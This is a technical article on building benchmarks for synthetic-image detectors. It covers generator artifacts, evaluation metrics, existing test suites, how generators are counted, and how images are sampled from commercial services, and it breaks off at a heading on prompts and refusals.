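# Designing a benchmark for synthetic-image detectors: GANs, diffusion models and commercial text-to-image services

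## What a fake-image detector does and what a benchmark of one measures

A synthetic-image detector is a program that estimates whether a camera or a generative model produced a picture. A benchmark consists of images of known origin and a rule for turning detectors' answers into comparable scores. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* that content moderators, forensic investigators and platform operators usually run published detectors as they are, because they lack the labelled images, computing power or expertise to retrain them. These users often rely mainly on benchmark scores to decide which detector to trust.

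Wholly generated images are a different target from deepfakes. Ren and colleagues use "deepfake" for an image that forges a person's identity, typically by swapping a face and leaving the rest of the photograph alone, whereas every pixel of a wholly generated image comes from a model and the subject can be anything. Skill at detecting one does not carry over to the other. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, retrained eleven detectors on wholly generated images and tested them on face swaps made with BlendFace. Ten of the eleven flagged fewer than 7% of the swaps.

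### From a picture to a verdict

A typical detector first crops or resizes the picture to the dimensions its neural network accepts. The network then extracts features, numbers that summarise the picture. *How AI-generated images are detected*, a summary of a survey led by Meiling Li of Fudan University, groups detectors mainly by where these features come from: the pixels themselves, the picture's frequency content (how much fine or coarse variation it contains), a large vision model trained for other purposes, or a mixture. The network condenses the features into a single score, and the program labels the picture "fake" if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "real" if it is below.

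A test of a detector needs photographs as well as fakes, because a program that always answers "fake" would score 100% on fakes alone. Li and colleagues therefore report accuracy on real and fake images separately. On images from R3GAN, a recent generator, a 2020 detector named CNNDetection recognised 98.6% of the photographs but only 2.3% of the fakes. On another test set, WFIR, the detector FreqNet caught 89.3% of the fakes but recognised only 30.2% of the photographs. Overall accuracy, about 50% for CNNDetection and 60% for FreqNet, does not show that in use CNNDetection would miss nearly every R3GAN image, while FreqNet would wrongly flag about seven in ten photographs.

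On images from new generators, detectors seem to lean towards "real" more often than towards "fake". In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran published detectors on images from seven recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2, and found that many of the detectors were clearly biased towards calling images real.

### How generators make images, and what they leave behind

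Detection is possible because the way a model builds an image can leave a trace in it. The three broad families of generator that matter for benchmarks build images differently.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image and a discriminator that tries to tell that image from the training photographs. Each improves in response to the other, as Shirvani (2026) describes in *Image Generation Models*, and after training the generator works alone. Many GANs start from a very small grid and enlarge it in steps, which is called upsampling, and researchers have traced telltale patterns to this process. One way to enlarge a grid is to insert zeros between its values and then smooth the result. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) shows mathematically that inserting zeros copies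 the small image's frequency spectrum into the high-frequency part of the large one. If the smoothing does not remove the copies, they appear as bright spots at regular positions in the spectrum, for instance at one quarter and three quarters of its width and height after two upsampling steps.

Experiments partly support this account. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) compared three versions of the GAN StyleGAN, trained on bedroom photographs and differing only in their upsampling method. The artifacts weakened as the method smoothed more heavily. However, *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that a generator with learnable filters could remove the high-frequency peaks once its training penalised errors in the spectrum. It concluded that upsampling alone cannot explain the differences between real and generated spectra. A benchmark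 designer should therefore treat the pattern as specific to particular architectures and training methods, so the next GAN may not show it.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Flow-matching models learn a field of directions that carries random noise to an image, and can do so in fewer steps. Modern systems of both kinds often work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and leave the last step to the decoder half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. This last step leaves the trace. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, explains that an image which has already come out of a decoder changes very little on a second trip through the same autoencoder, while a photograph changes more because it never had to fit the decoder. Pandey measures the change with a fixed, pretrained vision model:

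s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

v is the image, R(v) is the copy produced by passing it once through the autoencoder, φ is the vision model's numerical description of an image, and cos measures how closely the two descriptions point in the same direction. A high s means that the autoencoder barely changed the image's description, which suggests that a model generated the image.

The trace was very specific to the decoder. Pandey tested images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL, setting the threshold so that the method would flag 5% of matched photographs. The method caught 94–100% of the generated images when it used the generator's own decoder, but 7–42% when it used a nearly identical version. The gap was largest for Stable Diffusion XL, whose official release contains two versions of one autoencoder with slightly different weights. The method caught 7% of the XL images with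 one version and 100% with the other. Pandey found the matching version by searching after the planned test had failed, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. The method did no better than guessing on images from BigGAN, which has no autoencoder.

Detectors trained on this trace generalize poorly to generators with different autoencoders. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) proposes passing real photographs through an autoencoder and using the copies as training fakes, so that the autoencoder's trace is almost the only difference between the two classes. The resulting detector still worked after small changes to the generator. On 1,950 images from FLUX.1-dev, whose latent has 16 channels where most Stable Diffusion versions have 4, two versions of the detector caught 9.59% and 25.87%, and an older detector caught 3.18%. *Exploration of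 Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the training method and similarly found that a detector trained on one autoencoder's copies works on models that use that autoencoder and performs poorly on others.

Autoregressive models produce an image token by token, much as a language model produces text. Each token points to an entry in a codebook, a finite list of vectors fixed during training. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) describes how the model generates the tokens, looks up their vectors, arranges these into a feature map and decodes the map into pixels. Because the feature map consists only of codebook entries, running the decoder backwards on a generated image should yield vectors close to those entries. Photographs, and images from other autoregressive models, yield vectors further from them. *D³QE* (2025) adds a second cue, since generated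 and real images often differ in how frequently they use each codebook entry. The distance test requires access to the decoder, so it suits models with public weights.

In all three families the trace depends on a particular component, so the family name is only a rough guide to whether a detector will succeed. Generators that share a component can also differ in how hard they are to detect. In *REALIS*, a dataset of 1.43 million images, some real and the rest from 42 generators, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found that Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo were harder to detect on average than FLUX.1-dev, although all three models use the FLUX autoencoder. A benchmark therefore has to record the exact model version that produced each generated image.

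### When only a company's service is available

A researcher using an open model can fix the version, the prompt, the random seed and the output file, and can inspect the decoder. A closed commercial service offers much less control, and its architecture may be secret. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI declined to say whether its 2026 model Images 2.0 uses a diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid approach. Pandey could not assign Midjourney v5 or Adobe Firefly to any known design.

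The service also processes the researcher's prompt and the finished image. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two programming interfaces, and in one of them a language model automatically rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. Filters screen all prompts and all finished images, so some requests return no image. The file is a PNG unless the user asks for another format such as JPEG or WebP, which can add compression. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two additions to the file, a provenance record in its metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A sample from such a service reflects the model, the prompt rewriter, the filters and the file settings. A detector that does well on the sample may be responding to traces of any of these steps, and the researcher may be unable to tell which.

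### The numbers that benchmarks report

To define the usual metrics, suppose a detector examines 100 photographs and 100 generated images and, for simplicity, gives only five different scores.

| Score | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector labels every image in the top two rows as fake. Those rows contain 60 of the 100 generated images, so fake recall, the share of generated images labeled fake, is 60%. Some papers call this fake accuracy or the true positive rate. The remaining 40% is the false negative rate. The top two rows also contain 10 of the 100 photographs, so the false positive rate, the share of photographs labeled fake, is 10%.

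Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, here 60 fakes and 90 photographs out of 200 images, or 75%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on photographs and the accuracy on fakes, (90% + 60%) / 2, which is also 75%. The two are equal here only because the classes are the same size. With 900 photographs and 100 fakes, a program that always answered "real" would reach 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

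All four figures change with the threshold. At 0.8 the detector catches 40% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the photographs, and at 0.3 it catches 80% and wrongly flags 20%. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph, with ties counting half. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and the fake scores higher in 8,640 of them, counting each tie as half, so ROC-AUC is 0.864. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means photographs tend to score higher than fakes.

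Average precision also covers all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, and average precision weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained in moving down to it. In the example that is 0.40 × 40/42 + 0.20 × 60/70 + 0.20 × 80/100 + 0.15 × 95/145 + 0.05 × 100/200, or about 0.84. Average precision depends on the ratio of fakes to photographs in the test set. With ten times as many photographs and the same distribution of scores, it would fall to about 0.43, while ROC-AUC would stay at 0.864.

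Papers also report two other measures. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags photographs, here 20% at a threshold of 0.3. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of fakes caught when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a chosen share of photographs. Pandey reports recall at a 5% false positive rate and sets the threshold using only photographs, because a detector's operator can collect photographs but cannot know which generator will come next.

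Gushchin and colleagues prefer ROC-AUC as their main metric because it does not depend on a detector's threshold. But a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still be nearly useless at the threshold it ships with. In their results, the detector DMID reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.92 on images from a FLUX.1-dev variant but caught only 35% of them at the default threshold of 0.5. Tasnim, Uddin and Malik (2025) report a similar gap in *AI-Generated Image Detection*. On images from the first version of Stable Diffusion, a detector built on the vision model CLIP had an average precision of 90.8% but an accuracy of 52.8%. Most likely, the fakes did score higher than the photographs, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

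Moving the threshold can recover part of the loss. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes a detector that caught 17.8% of the fake images in one test set at its original threshold. Three other thresholds, each set so that 5% of a reference set of photographs would score above it, raised the figure to between 25.6% and 39.0%, with false positive rates of 0.8% to 1.9% on that test set. ROC-AUC did not change, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the images.

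When a test contains several generators, the overall score depends on how their results are combined. Suppose the 100 generated images in the example consist of 80 from generator A, of which the detector catches 56, and 20 from generator B, of which it catches 4. The pooled recall is still 60%. The generator-macro average, which scores each generator separately and weights the scores equally, is the mean of 70% and 20%, or 45%. Gushchin and colleagues apply the same idea to ROC-AUC, comparing each generator's images with one shared pool of photographs before averaging.

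### Three claims that a score may be taken to support

People use benchmark scores to draw conclusions, and the same score can suggest several. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies validity theory, which studies when a measurement justifies an inference, to machine learning. Under its approach, researchers state the inference they intend to draw, give evidence for and against the conditions it depends on, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Common inferences about image detectors concern their accuracy on familiar data, generalisation to other models or datasets, and robustness to changes in the image. These three roughly match the criteria in the Fudan survey.

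A good score suggests at least that the detector recognises images from the generators in the test. Even this inference requires the test's photographs and fakes to differ only in origin. Otherwise the detector can succeed by using a shortcut, a difference that has nothing to do with generation. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, the researchers' training photographs carried WebP compression traces, and they concluded that their detector had learned to associate those traces with real images. Such a detector could score well on any test whose photographs had been compressed the same way.

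A bolder inference is that the detector will recognise images from generators that do not exist yet. Testing it requires held-out generators, whose images appear in the test but not in the training data, and preferably ones newer than any the detector has seen. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors with 91–96% balanced accuracy on GenImage, a 2023 collection from eight generators, fell to 52–79% on images from more recent generators. Their photographs also came from a different source than GenImage's, so the newer generators may not account for the whole drop. A single held-out generator is weak evidence in any case. Gushchin and colleagues found that Playground v2.5, which they held out of training, was easier to detect than several generators that the detectors had trained on. If the held-out generators resemble the training ones, the test provides little evidence about a future model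 with a new decoder, and the FLUX.1-dev result above shows that a new decoder can matter a lot.

The third inference is that the detector will work on images found online, most of which people and platforms have recompressed, resized or screenshotted. Pandey found that one resize followed by a JPEG re-save, or a mild blur, lowered the recall of detectors trained on the autoencoder trace by 19 to 27 percentage points. Gushchin and colleagues tested detectors on images before and after a random chain of one to five alterations. On the hardest altered images, the best conventional off-the-shelf detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.550, close to guessing, and the best detector trained on the study's own data reached 0.752. Such a chain lets researchers measure the effect of each severity level, but they choose the mix of alterations themselves. Images gathered from the web have the real mix, but researchers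 usually don't know which generator made them.

No single collection of images serves all three purposes equally well, so a benchmark's builders have to decide which inference they want it to support. In practice, this means choosing which generators to cover, how to sample closed services, which generators to keep out of training, how closely to match the photographs to the fakes, and how to summarise results that vary widely between generators.

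## Test collections assembled from many generators

Most benchmarks for image detectors start with a list of generators, and researchers combine photographs with images they produce or download from each one. The choice of generators limits what a detector's score can show. High accuracy on GANs from 2019 is weak evidence that a detector will work on diffusion models, and a benchmark that lists thousands of models may draw nearly all its images from a handful of decoders. Researchers have changed their idea of good coverage several times since 2019, and developers still report results on benchmarks from every stage.

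### The first suites

Later test collections followed the pattern of ForenSynths, which some papers call CNNSpot. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues introduced it in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). They trained a detector on images from one GAN, ProGAN, with photographs from the LSUN collection as the real class, and tested it on images from other generators. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) count 362,000 generated images from 11 models in ForenSynths. Six of the models are GANs, including BigGAN, StarGAN and StyleGAN. The other five include one that brightens dark photographs, one that enlarges small ones and one that swaps faces. At this stage, coverage included any picture that a convolutional neural network, the standard vision network of the time, had produced or altered.

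The ForenSynths detector worked on other models without much adaptation because the networks of the day left detectable fingerprints. The paper's discussion warned that generators might improve until these fingerprints vanish. It also noted that a forger usually needs only one image, and so can generate many and keep one that scores below the detector's threshold. A benchmark that draws images at random does not measure the risk of such selection, however many generators it includes.

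In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) showed that a detector trained on GAN images fails on newer kinds of generator. Such a detector learns the patterns that make a GAN image fake and puts everything else, including diffusion images, into a "sink" class labelled real. Ojha and colleagues instead took features from a large vision-language model not trained to tell real images from fake ones, and gave each new image the label of the most similar known example. On diffusion and autoregressive models absent from training, this raised accuracy by 25.90 percentage points over the best earlier method, and mean average precision (average precision averaged over generators) by 15.07 points. Their test set, known as UniversalFakeDetect, builds on ForenSynths and, by Park and Owens's count, adds four newer models and 10,000 images.

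In the same year, Zhu, Chen and colleagues built *GenImage* for scale. They combined all 1,331,167 photographs in their version of ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with 1,350,000 fakes. The fakes came from seven diffusion models (Midjourney V5, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, ADM, GLIDE, Wukong and VQDM) and one GAN, BigGAN. Most generators received the prompt "photo of" followed by a class name. Wukong received a Chinese translation, while ADM and BigGAN took the class label directly. Each generator made about 168 images of every class, so no generator dominates the pooled score. The content is narrow because every prompt names only one object. The photographs and fakes also differ in file format and size, which detectors can use as a shortcut.

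*PatchCraft* (2023) introduced the fourth older standard, AIGCDetectBenchmark. The benchmark covers 17 generators, both GANs and diffusion models. Li and colleagues date 13 of them to 2022 or earlier and the other four to 2023.

### Wider lists

*WildFake* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains about 2.7 million generated images, sorted by type of generator, architecture, weights, version and age. The researchers ran some generators themselves, took samples that others had published alongside their code, and gathered pictures that users had shared from Midjourney and on the model-sharing site Civitai. The shared pictures resemble what people actually post, but Park and Owens object that a researcher often cannot tell which model made such a picture. With the published samples, a model's makers may have picked their best. The default test set is a random fifth of each generator's images,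 so it contains no generator held out from training.

AIGIBench, the 2025 suite from Li and colleagues, has 23 subsets from named generation methods. Six come from GANs that turn random numbers into images, seven from text-to-image diffusion models, five from face-swapping tools and five from tools that place a given person or object in a new picture. Two more subsets come from social media and AI-art sites. The researchers used Google's Gemini to write prompts in sets of 1,000, each 20 to 25 words long. They removed near-duplicates, discarded images with low automatic aesthetic scores, and screened out obvious fakes by hand. This filtering makes the test more like the case of a forger who picks the best of many attempts, but the detection scores therefore don't reflect a generator's typical output.

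Park and Owens used the most generators in their dataset, *Community Forensics*. They downloaded text-to-image models in order of popularity from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. These models all run through one software library, so a single script could generate images from each. The 4,763 models produced about 403 images apiece, or 1.9 million images. Park and Owens added 774,000 images from 19 hand-picked models, including GANs and an autoregressive model, and kept 21 other models for testing, 11 of them commercial. The total is 4,803 models and 2.7 million generated images. According to the dataset page on Hugging Face, each image has a record of its model, prompt, file format and size, and a smaller version with about 11% of the data is available.

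The table compares these suites with the REALIS dataset of Gushchin and colleagues, which approaches coverage differently. A dash marks missing information.

| Suite | Generator families | Newest generator | Closed services | Source of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForenSynths | GANs and image-altering networks | StyleGAN2 (2019) | 0 | LSUN for training |
| GenImage | Seven diffusion models, one GAN | Midjourney V5 (2023) | 1 | ImageNet |
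| AIGCDetectBenchmark | GANs and diffusion models | Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | At least 1 | — |
| WildFake | Diffusion models, GANs, autoregressive and similar models | Models from 2023 | At least 1 | Public datasets including COCO, ImageNet and LAION-5B |
| AIGIBench | GANs and diffusion models, plus face swaps | Imagen 3 (2024) | 3 | — |
| Community Forensics | Almost entirely latent diffusion, plus a few GANs and others | Imagen 3 (2024) | 9 | Eleven datasets including LAION, ImageNet and COCO |
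| REALIS | Diffusion, flow-matching and autoregressive models | GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 9 | Web images from the PixelProse collection |

Most suites include few closed services. Gushchin and colleagues compared 22 earlier suites and found only two with more than four, OpenFake with seven and Community Forensics with eleven. Two of those eleven are FLUX.1 models whose weights anyone can download, so only nine are closed.

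The source of the real images can change a detector's score as much as the generators do. Park and Owens could not redistribute some of their photographs, so they made a public version of their test that pairs the same generated images with photographs from two openly licensed datasets. A detector trained on GenImage scored 81.8% on the original version and 88.6% on the public one. The original version may also lose images over time, because some of its photographs are available only through web links that can stop working.

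### How developers use the older suites now

Developers still train detectors on ProGAN images from 2019. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) describes a detector trained only on ProGAN images and their real counterparts that reaches 97.3% average accuracy on UniversalFakeDetect, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. Li and colleagues use two training settings. One has 72,000 ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, and the other adds images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

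The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) explains why detectors are often trained on very few generators and tested on many others. If a detector still recognises images from the other generators, it has probably learned something common to generated images instead of memorising one model's fingerprint. This is a sensible way to compare detection methods, but a poor guide to how well a working detector can perform, because the operator would train it on every generator available.

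Papers now use UniversalFakeDetect, GenImage and AIGCDetectBenchmark mainly for headline results. *PatchCraft* reported an average accuracy of 89.85% across 17 generators in 2023. By November 2026, *SlopeGuard* had reported 97.5% on AIGCDetectBenchmark, with more than 90% on 16 of its 17 generators. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged 96.40% balanced accuracy over eight suites they call standard and 93.74% over three collections of web images. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish good detectors from better ones on the old suites.

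Scores on these collections are also a poor predictor of performance on newer images. Gushchin and colleagues ran the published detector RINE on GenImage and on REALIS-Expert, a subset of recent images chosen to be hard. Its ROC-AUC was 0.973 on GenImage and 0.547 on the REALIS-Expert images from open-weight generators.

Other researchers build new collections from old ones. Du, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?*, sampled 19 public datasets to build a collection of more than 330,000 images covering 98 kinds of forgery, including face swaps and altered documents. Reusing datasets saves effort, but the new collection inherits whatever shortcuts the old ones contain.

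### Why the number of models is a poor measure

Community Forensics has about 34 times as many models as the next largest suite, but 4,766 of the 4,782 that supply its training images are latent diffusion models. The rest are 12 GANs, three diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and one autoregressive model. A detector that caught every latent diffusion image and missed every other fake would have a fake recall of 99.67%, averaged equally over those 4,782 models. Park and Owens avoid this problem by testing on a separate set of 21 models, six of which are open latent diffusion models.

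A large fraction of the downloaded models adapt Stable Diffusion to a particular style or subject, often with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. These adaptations usually keep the original decoder, which produces much of the trace that detectors look for. Testing on a thousand of them may therefore add little evidence about whether a detector will recognise images from a model with a different decoder.

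Variance offers one way to express the difference between number and variety. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, split the spread of a mixed set of fakes into two parts:

Var(X) = E_G[Var(X | G)] + Var_G(E[X | G])

X is the numerical description of a generated image and G is the generator that made it. The first term on the right is the average spread among images from a single generator, and the second is the spread between the generators' averages. If X captures traces of generation, including fifty adaptations that leave the same trace raises the model count by fifty but barely changes the second term. Including one generator with a new decoder could increase that term considerably.

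Papers differ in how they count generators. Li and colleagues count 22 generation methods in WildFake, while Gushchin and colleagues count 23. Li and colleagues list 25 methods for their own suite, which seems to include the two collections from websites, whose generators are unknown. GenImage counts Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 as two of its eight generators, although they differ mainly in how long they were trained. A detector trained on 1.4 images scored 99.7% on 1.5 images and 98.2% on Wukong images, but 54.9% on Midjourney images, so GenImage's eight generators behave more like six.

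### Does training on more generators help?

The number of generators can matter in training. Park and Owens trained detectors on between 3 and 3,333 of the latent diffusion models they had downloaded. They kept the total at 100,000 generated images, so each model supplied about 33,000 images when there were 3 models and about 30 when there were 3,333. They repeated every setting with ten random selections of models and tested the detectors on several types of generators.

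Performance rose steadily with the number of training models and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. Although every training model was a latent diffusion model, performance also rose on GANs and pixel-based diffusion models, and it improved most on these unfamiliar types. So the adaptations are not just copies, and Park and Owens suggest that they differ in subject matter, in image processing such as resizing, and sometimes in architecture. Some may also have altered decoders, and Pandey's experiments showed that even slightly different decoder weights can change the trace.

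In another comparison, one detector was trained on images from 1,000 randomly chosen models and another on images from the 10 most downloaded. The detector trained on 1,000 models did better at every number of training images, and both levelled off at around 27,000 images. The gap was wider in accuracy than in mean average precision, which does not depend on the threshold, so a greater variety of models seems to help particularly with setting the threshold between real and fake.

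Per model, the varied hand-picked generators were more useful for training than the similar downloaded ones. Park and Owens trained one detector on 1.9 million images from the 4,763 downloaded models and another on 774,000 images from the 19 hand-picked ones. The two detectors performed about equally well on commercial generators, and a detector trained on both sets beat either. However, each hand-picked model supplied about 100 times as many images as a downloaded one.

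On the 21 test models, the best detector trained on Community Forensics reached 89.2% accuracy. A detector trained on GenImage's eight generators reached 81.8%, while one trained on RED140's 140 generators reached only 56.2%. The comparison is rough because GenImage has about ten times as many images as RED140 and the GenImage detector used a different network. Still, the results suggest that training on more generators does not necessarily produce a better detector.

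Qin and colleagues found that training on more generators can make detectors worse. They built training sets of 8,000 photographs and 8,000 fakes, with the fakes divided among one to eight GenImage models, and another set from thousands of models. Adding generators made the fakes more varied but not the photographs. The Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the real and fake averages with the spread inside each class, fell, and so did accuracy on validation images. Detectors improved with the first few additional generators and then got worse, a pattern the paper calls "benefit then conflict".

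Two differences between the studies probably explain part of the conflict. Qin and colleagues had far fewer fakes to divide among generators. Their validation accuracy also measures how hard a mixed set is to separate, whereas Park and Owens measured how well training carries over to generators outside the set. A mixed set can be harder to learn and still produce a detector that generalizes better. Many detectors train only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained vision model, and in both studies these did worse on varied data than detectors that trained the whole network.

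### A way to sort generators

If the number of generators is a poor measure, a designer needs another way to decide whether a new generator adds anything to a list. The family names used in papers are too loose for this. WildFake's list of diffusion "architectures" includes Midjourney, a commercial product, and counts DDPM and DDIM separately, although DDIM is mainly a faster way to sample from the same kind of model. This makes its results hard to interpret. A detector trained only on WildFake's Midjourney images scored 99.9% on images from VQDM, another diffusion model, while the same pairing in GenImage gave 52.5%. The two studies used different networks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the WildFake detector may have relied on some feature of the collection.

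A designer can record five things about each generator instead:

- its architecture, meaning both the method (GAN, diffusion, flow matching or autoregressive) and the type of network;
- its decoder, down to the exact version;
- the resolution of its images;
- its release date;
- whether its weights are public or only a company's service offers it.

Generators that match on all five entries form one group. The suite takes one or two generators from each group before adding more from any group, and the main average weights all groups equally. For a closed service, the first two entries will often be "unknown", and such a service should form its own group.

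REALIS provides a test of this scheme. Kandinsky 5, Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev share the FLUX autoencoder, so sorting by decoder alone would group them together, but the first two proved harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev. Kandinsky 5 was the hardest generator in REALIS-Expert, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.64. The five-part record distinguishes all three, because Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use different kinds of transformer network and both came out in 2025, a year after FLUX.1-dev.

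Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the images. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo appear in REALIS-Expert, whose images passed a stricter quality check and came from regions where real and generated images look alike, while FLUX.1-dev appears in the ordinary test set. The researchers caution that the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture, training and image selection. The scheme depends only on the weaker conclusion that a shared decoder does not guarantee equal difficulty.

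Another pair in REALIS, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version, would probably match on all five entries in the scheme, since Turbo is a variant trained to produce an image in fewer steps. Yet detectors averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on Turbo images and 0.87 on images from the ordinary version. Adding the number of generation steps as a sixth entry would separate them. Gushchin and colleagues used speed as one of their three criteria for choosing generators, along with generation method and the combination of model size and release date. However, speed has no consistent effect on difficulty, because Z-Image-Turbo also works in few steps and was among the hardest to detect.

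Such a record prevents near-duplicates from filling a list, but it does not predict which generators will be hard to detect. The sixth entry, whether a model is open or closed, hardly affected difficulty in REALIS-Expert, where detectors trained on REALIS averaged 0.754 on open models and 0.744 on closed ones. It belongs in the record because it determines how much a researcher can know and control about a sample.

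### Whether to keep GANs

Researchers disagree about whether a modern suite should include GANs. Gushchin and colleagues left them out after preliminary tests of two text-to-image GANs, DF-GAN and GALIP. Both followed detailed prompts badly, so their images would not have shown the same subjects as the photographs. Most detectors also caught these images almost perfectly, so including them would have raised the average score without showing how well detectors handle current generators.

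The second problem can be large. AIGIBench's noise-to-image and text-to-image subsets cover six GANs and seven diffusion models. A detector that catches every GAN image and 60% of the diffusion images would have a recall of 78% when averaged equally across those generators. The two GANs that Gushchin and colleagues rejected are also the only GANs among Community Forensics' 21 test models.

There is less evidence against GANs in general. Gushchin and colleagues tested two GANs and gave no scores for them, and other GANs are hard for some detectors. For example, the older detector CNNDetection missed almost all images from R3GAN, one of the GANs that Li and colleagues kept. Forgers can also keep using GANs after better tools appear. The ForenSynths paper noted in 2019 that most documented visual fakes had come from ordinary editing software such as Photoshop, so forgers do not always choose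 the newest method.

A test suite also needs GAN images to show whether a detector has lost the ability to recognize them while learning to detect newer generators. In GenImage, a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 52.0% on BigGAN images, barely better than guessing. REALIS offers indirect evidence of forgetting. When Gushchin and colleagues retrained three published detectors (RINE, SAFE and UFD) on REALIS images, the detectors' ROC-AUC on GenImage fell by 9 to 11 points on a 100-point scale. Several other detectors, which had started with lower scores, improved. Seven of GenImage's eight generators are diffusion models, so the drop is weak evidence about GANs in particular.

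Scoring GAN images separately and leaving them out of the main average would preserve the test for forgetting without inflating that average. The GAN group would need its own photographs because generators such as StyleGAN3 and R3GAN take random numbers instead of prompts. A designer cannot match their images to photographs through descriptions and would have to match by category, such as faces with faces.

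## Samples taken from closed commercial services

A detector's results on open-weight models poorly predict its results on closed services, so a benchmark needs images from both. In Jiang and colleagues' DailyBench tests, the published detector ForgeLens caught fewer than 1% of the images from the open-weight models Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 and Z-Image. It caught 98.9% of the images from OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 and none from Google's Nano Banana 2. A stronger detector, DINO-Det, caught 87% of FLUX.1 images and 29% of Nano Banana 2 images.

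Researchers control little of what a closed service does to a prompt or a file, so the records they keep while collecting a sample limit how useful it can be.

### Choosing a route to the service

A service's programming interface (API) accepts scripted requests and lets the researcher fix some settings. The service's app or website returns what ordinary users get, including any added processing, but usually requires manual work and offers fewer settings. Existing image collections made by others are free, and may be the only source for a model that the company has withdrawn.

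Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, used all of these routes to build Treasure, a benchmark of 64 generators with about 5,000 images from each. They count 20 of the generators as closed. They took images for 27 generators from existing benchmarks and public datasets, ran 21 models themselves, and obtained images from the other 16 through what they call APIs. Their links for those 16 include ordinary web apps, such as Midjourney's site and ChatGPT's image page. Others, such as seedream-4.io and flux-2.studio, look like resellers' sites. A reseller may run a different version of the model or recompress the file, and the researcher has no way to check. A model offered through a paid interface is also not necessarily closed. FLUX.2 is on the API list, but Jiang and colleagues count it as open.

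Benchmarks commonly reuse commercial images from existing collections. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images from 33 generators without generating any of the commercial ones. Synthbuster, a 2024 collection by Quentin Bammey, supplied 1,000 images each from Midjourney v5, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. Images from newer services, including Midjourney v7, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, came from OpenFake, a collection of about four million images.

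In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the commercial images for their test set, RealWorldBench, from a collection that the company Rapidata had published to compare which commercial generators people prefer. They sent the same captions to open models so that the open and closed images would show similar subjects.

Reused collections can overlap. RealWorldBench and OpenFake both include images from Frames, Halfmoon and Aurora, three commercial generators that few other benchmarks cover, so they may share some of the same images. Anyone who trains on one benchmark and tests on the other should search for duplicates first.

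### Recording the version and the date

Companies reuse product names, so a name alone does not identify a generator. Google's Nano Banana, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro are separate models. In Treasure, the detector PLM, which detects fine pixel-level traces, caught 98.6% of Nano Banana images and none of the Nano Banana Pro images. Version numbers matter too, since a detector trained on all of OpenFake caught 97.2% of images from Recraft v2 but 70.1% from Recraft v3, according to Lee and colleagues.

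The record for each image should include the exact model identifier, the name shown to users, the date of the request and the route used to access the model. Some collections record part of this. OpenFake's labels include "Aurora-20-1-25" and "Frames-23-1-25", which appear to contain dates. RealWorldBench lists "Ideogram" with no version. Treasure counts "GPT-4o" and "Sora-image" as two generators, although both are OpenAI product names and may refer to the same image model.

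A company can also update a model without changing the model's name. To help detect this, researchers can send the same small set of prompts at the start and end of collection and run the same detectors on both batches of images. A large change in scores would be a reason to split the sample by date.

### Prompts and refusals

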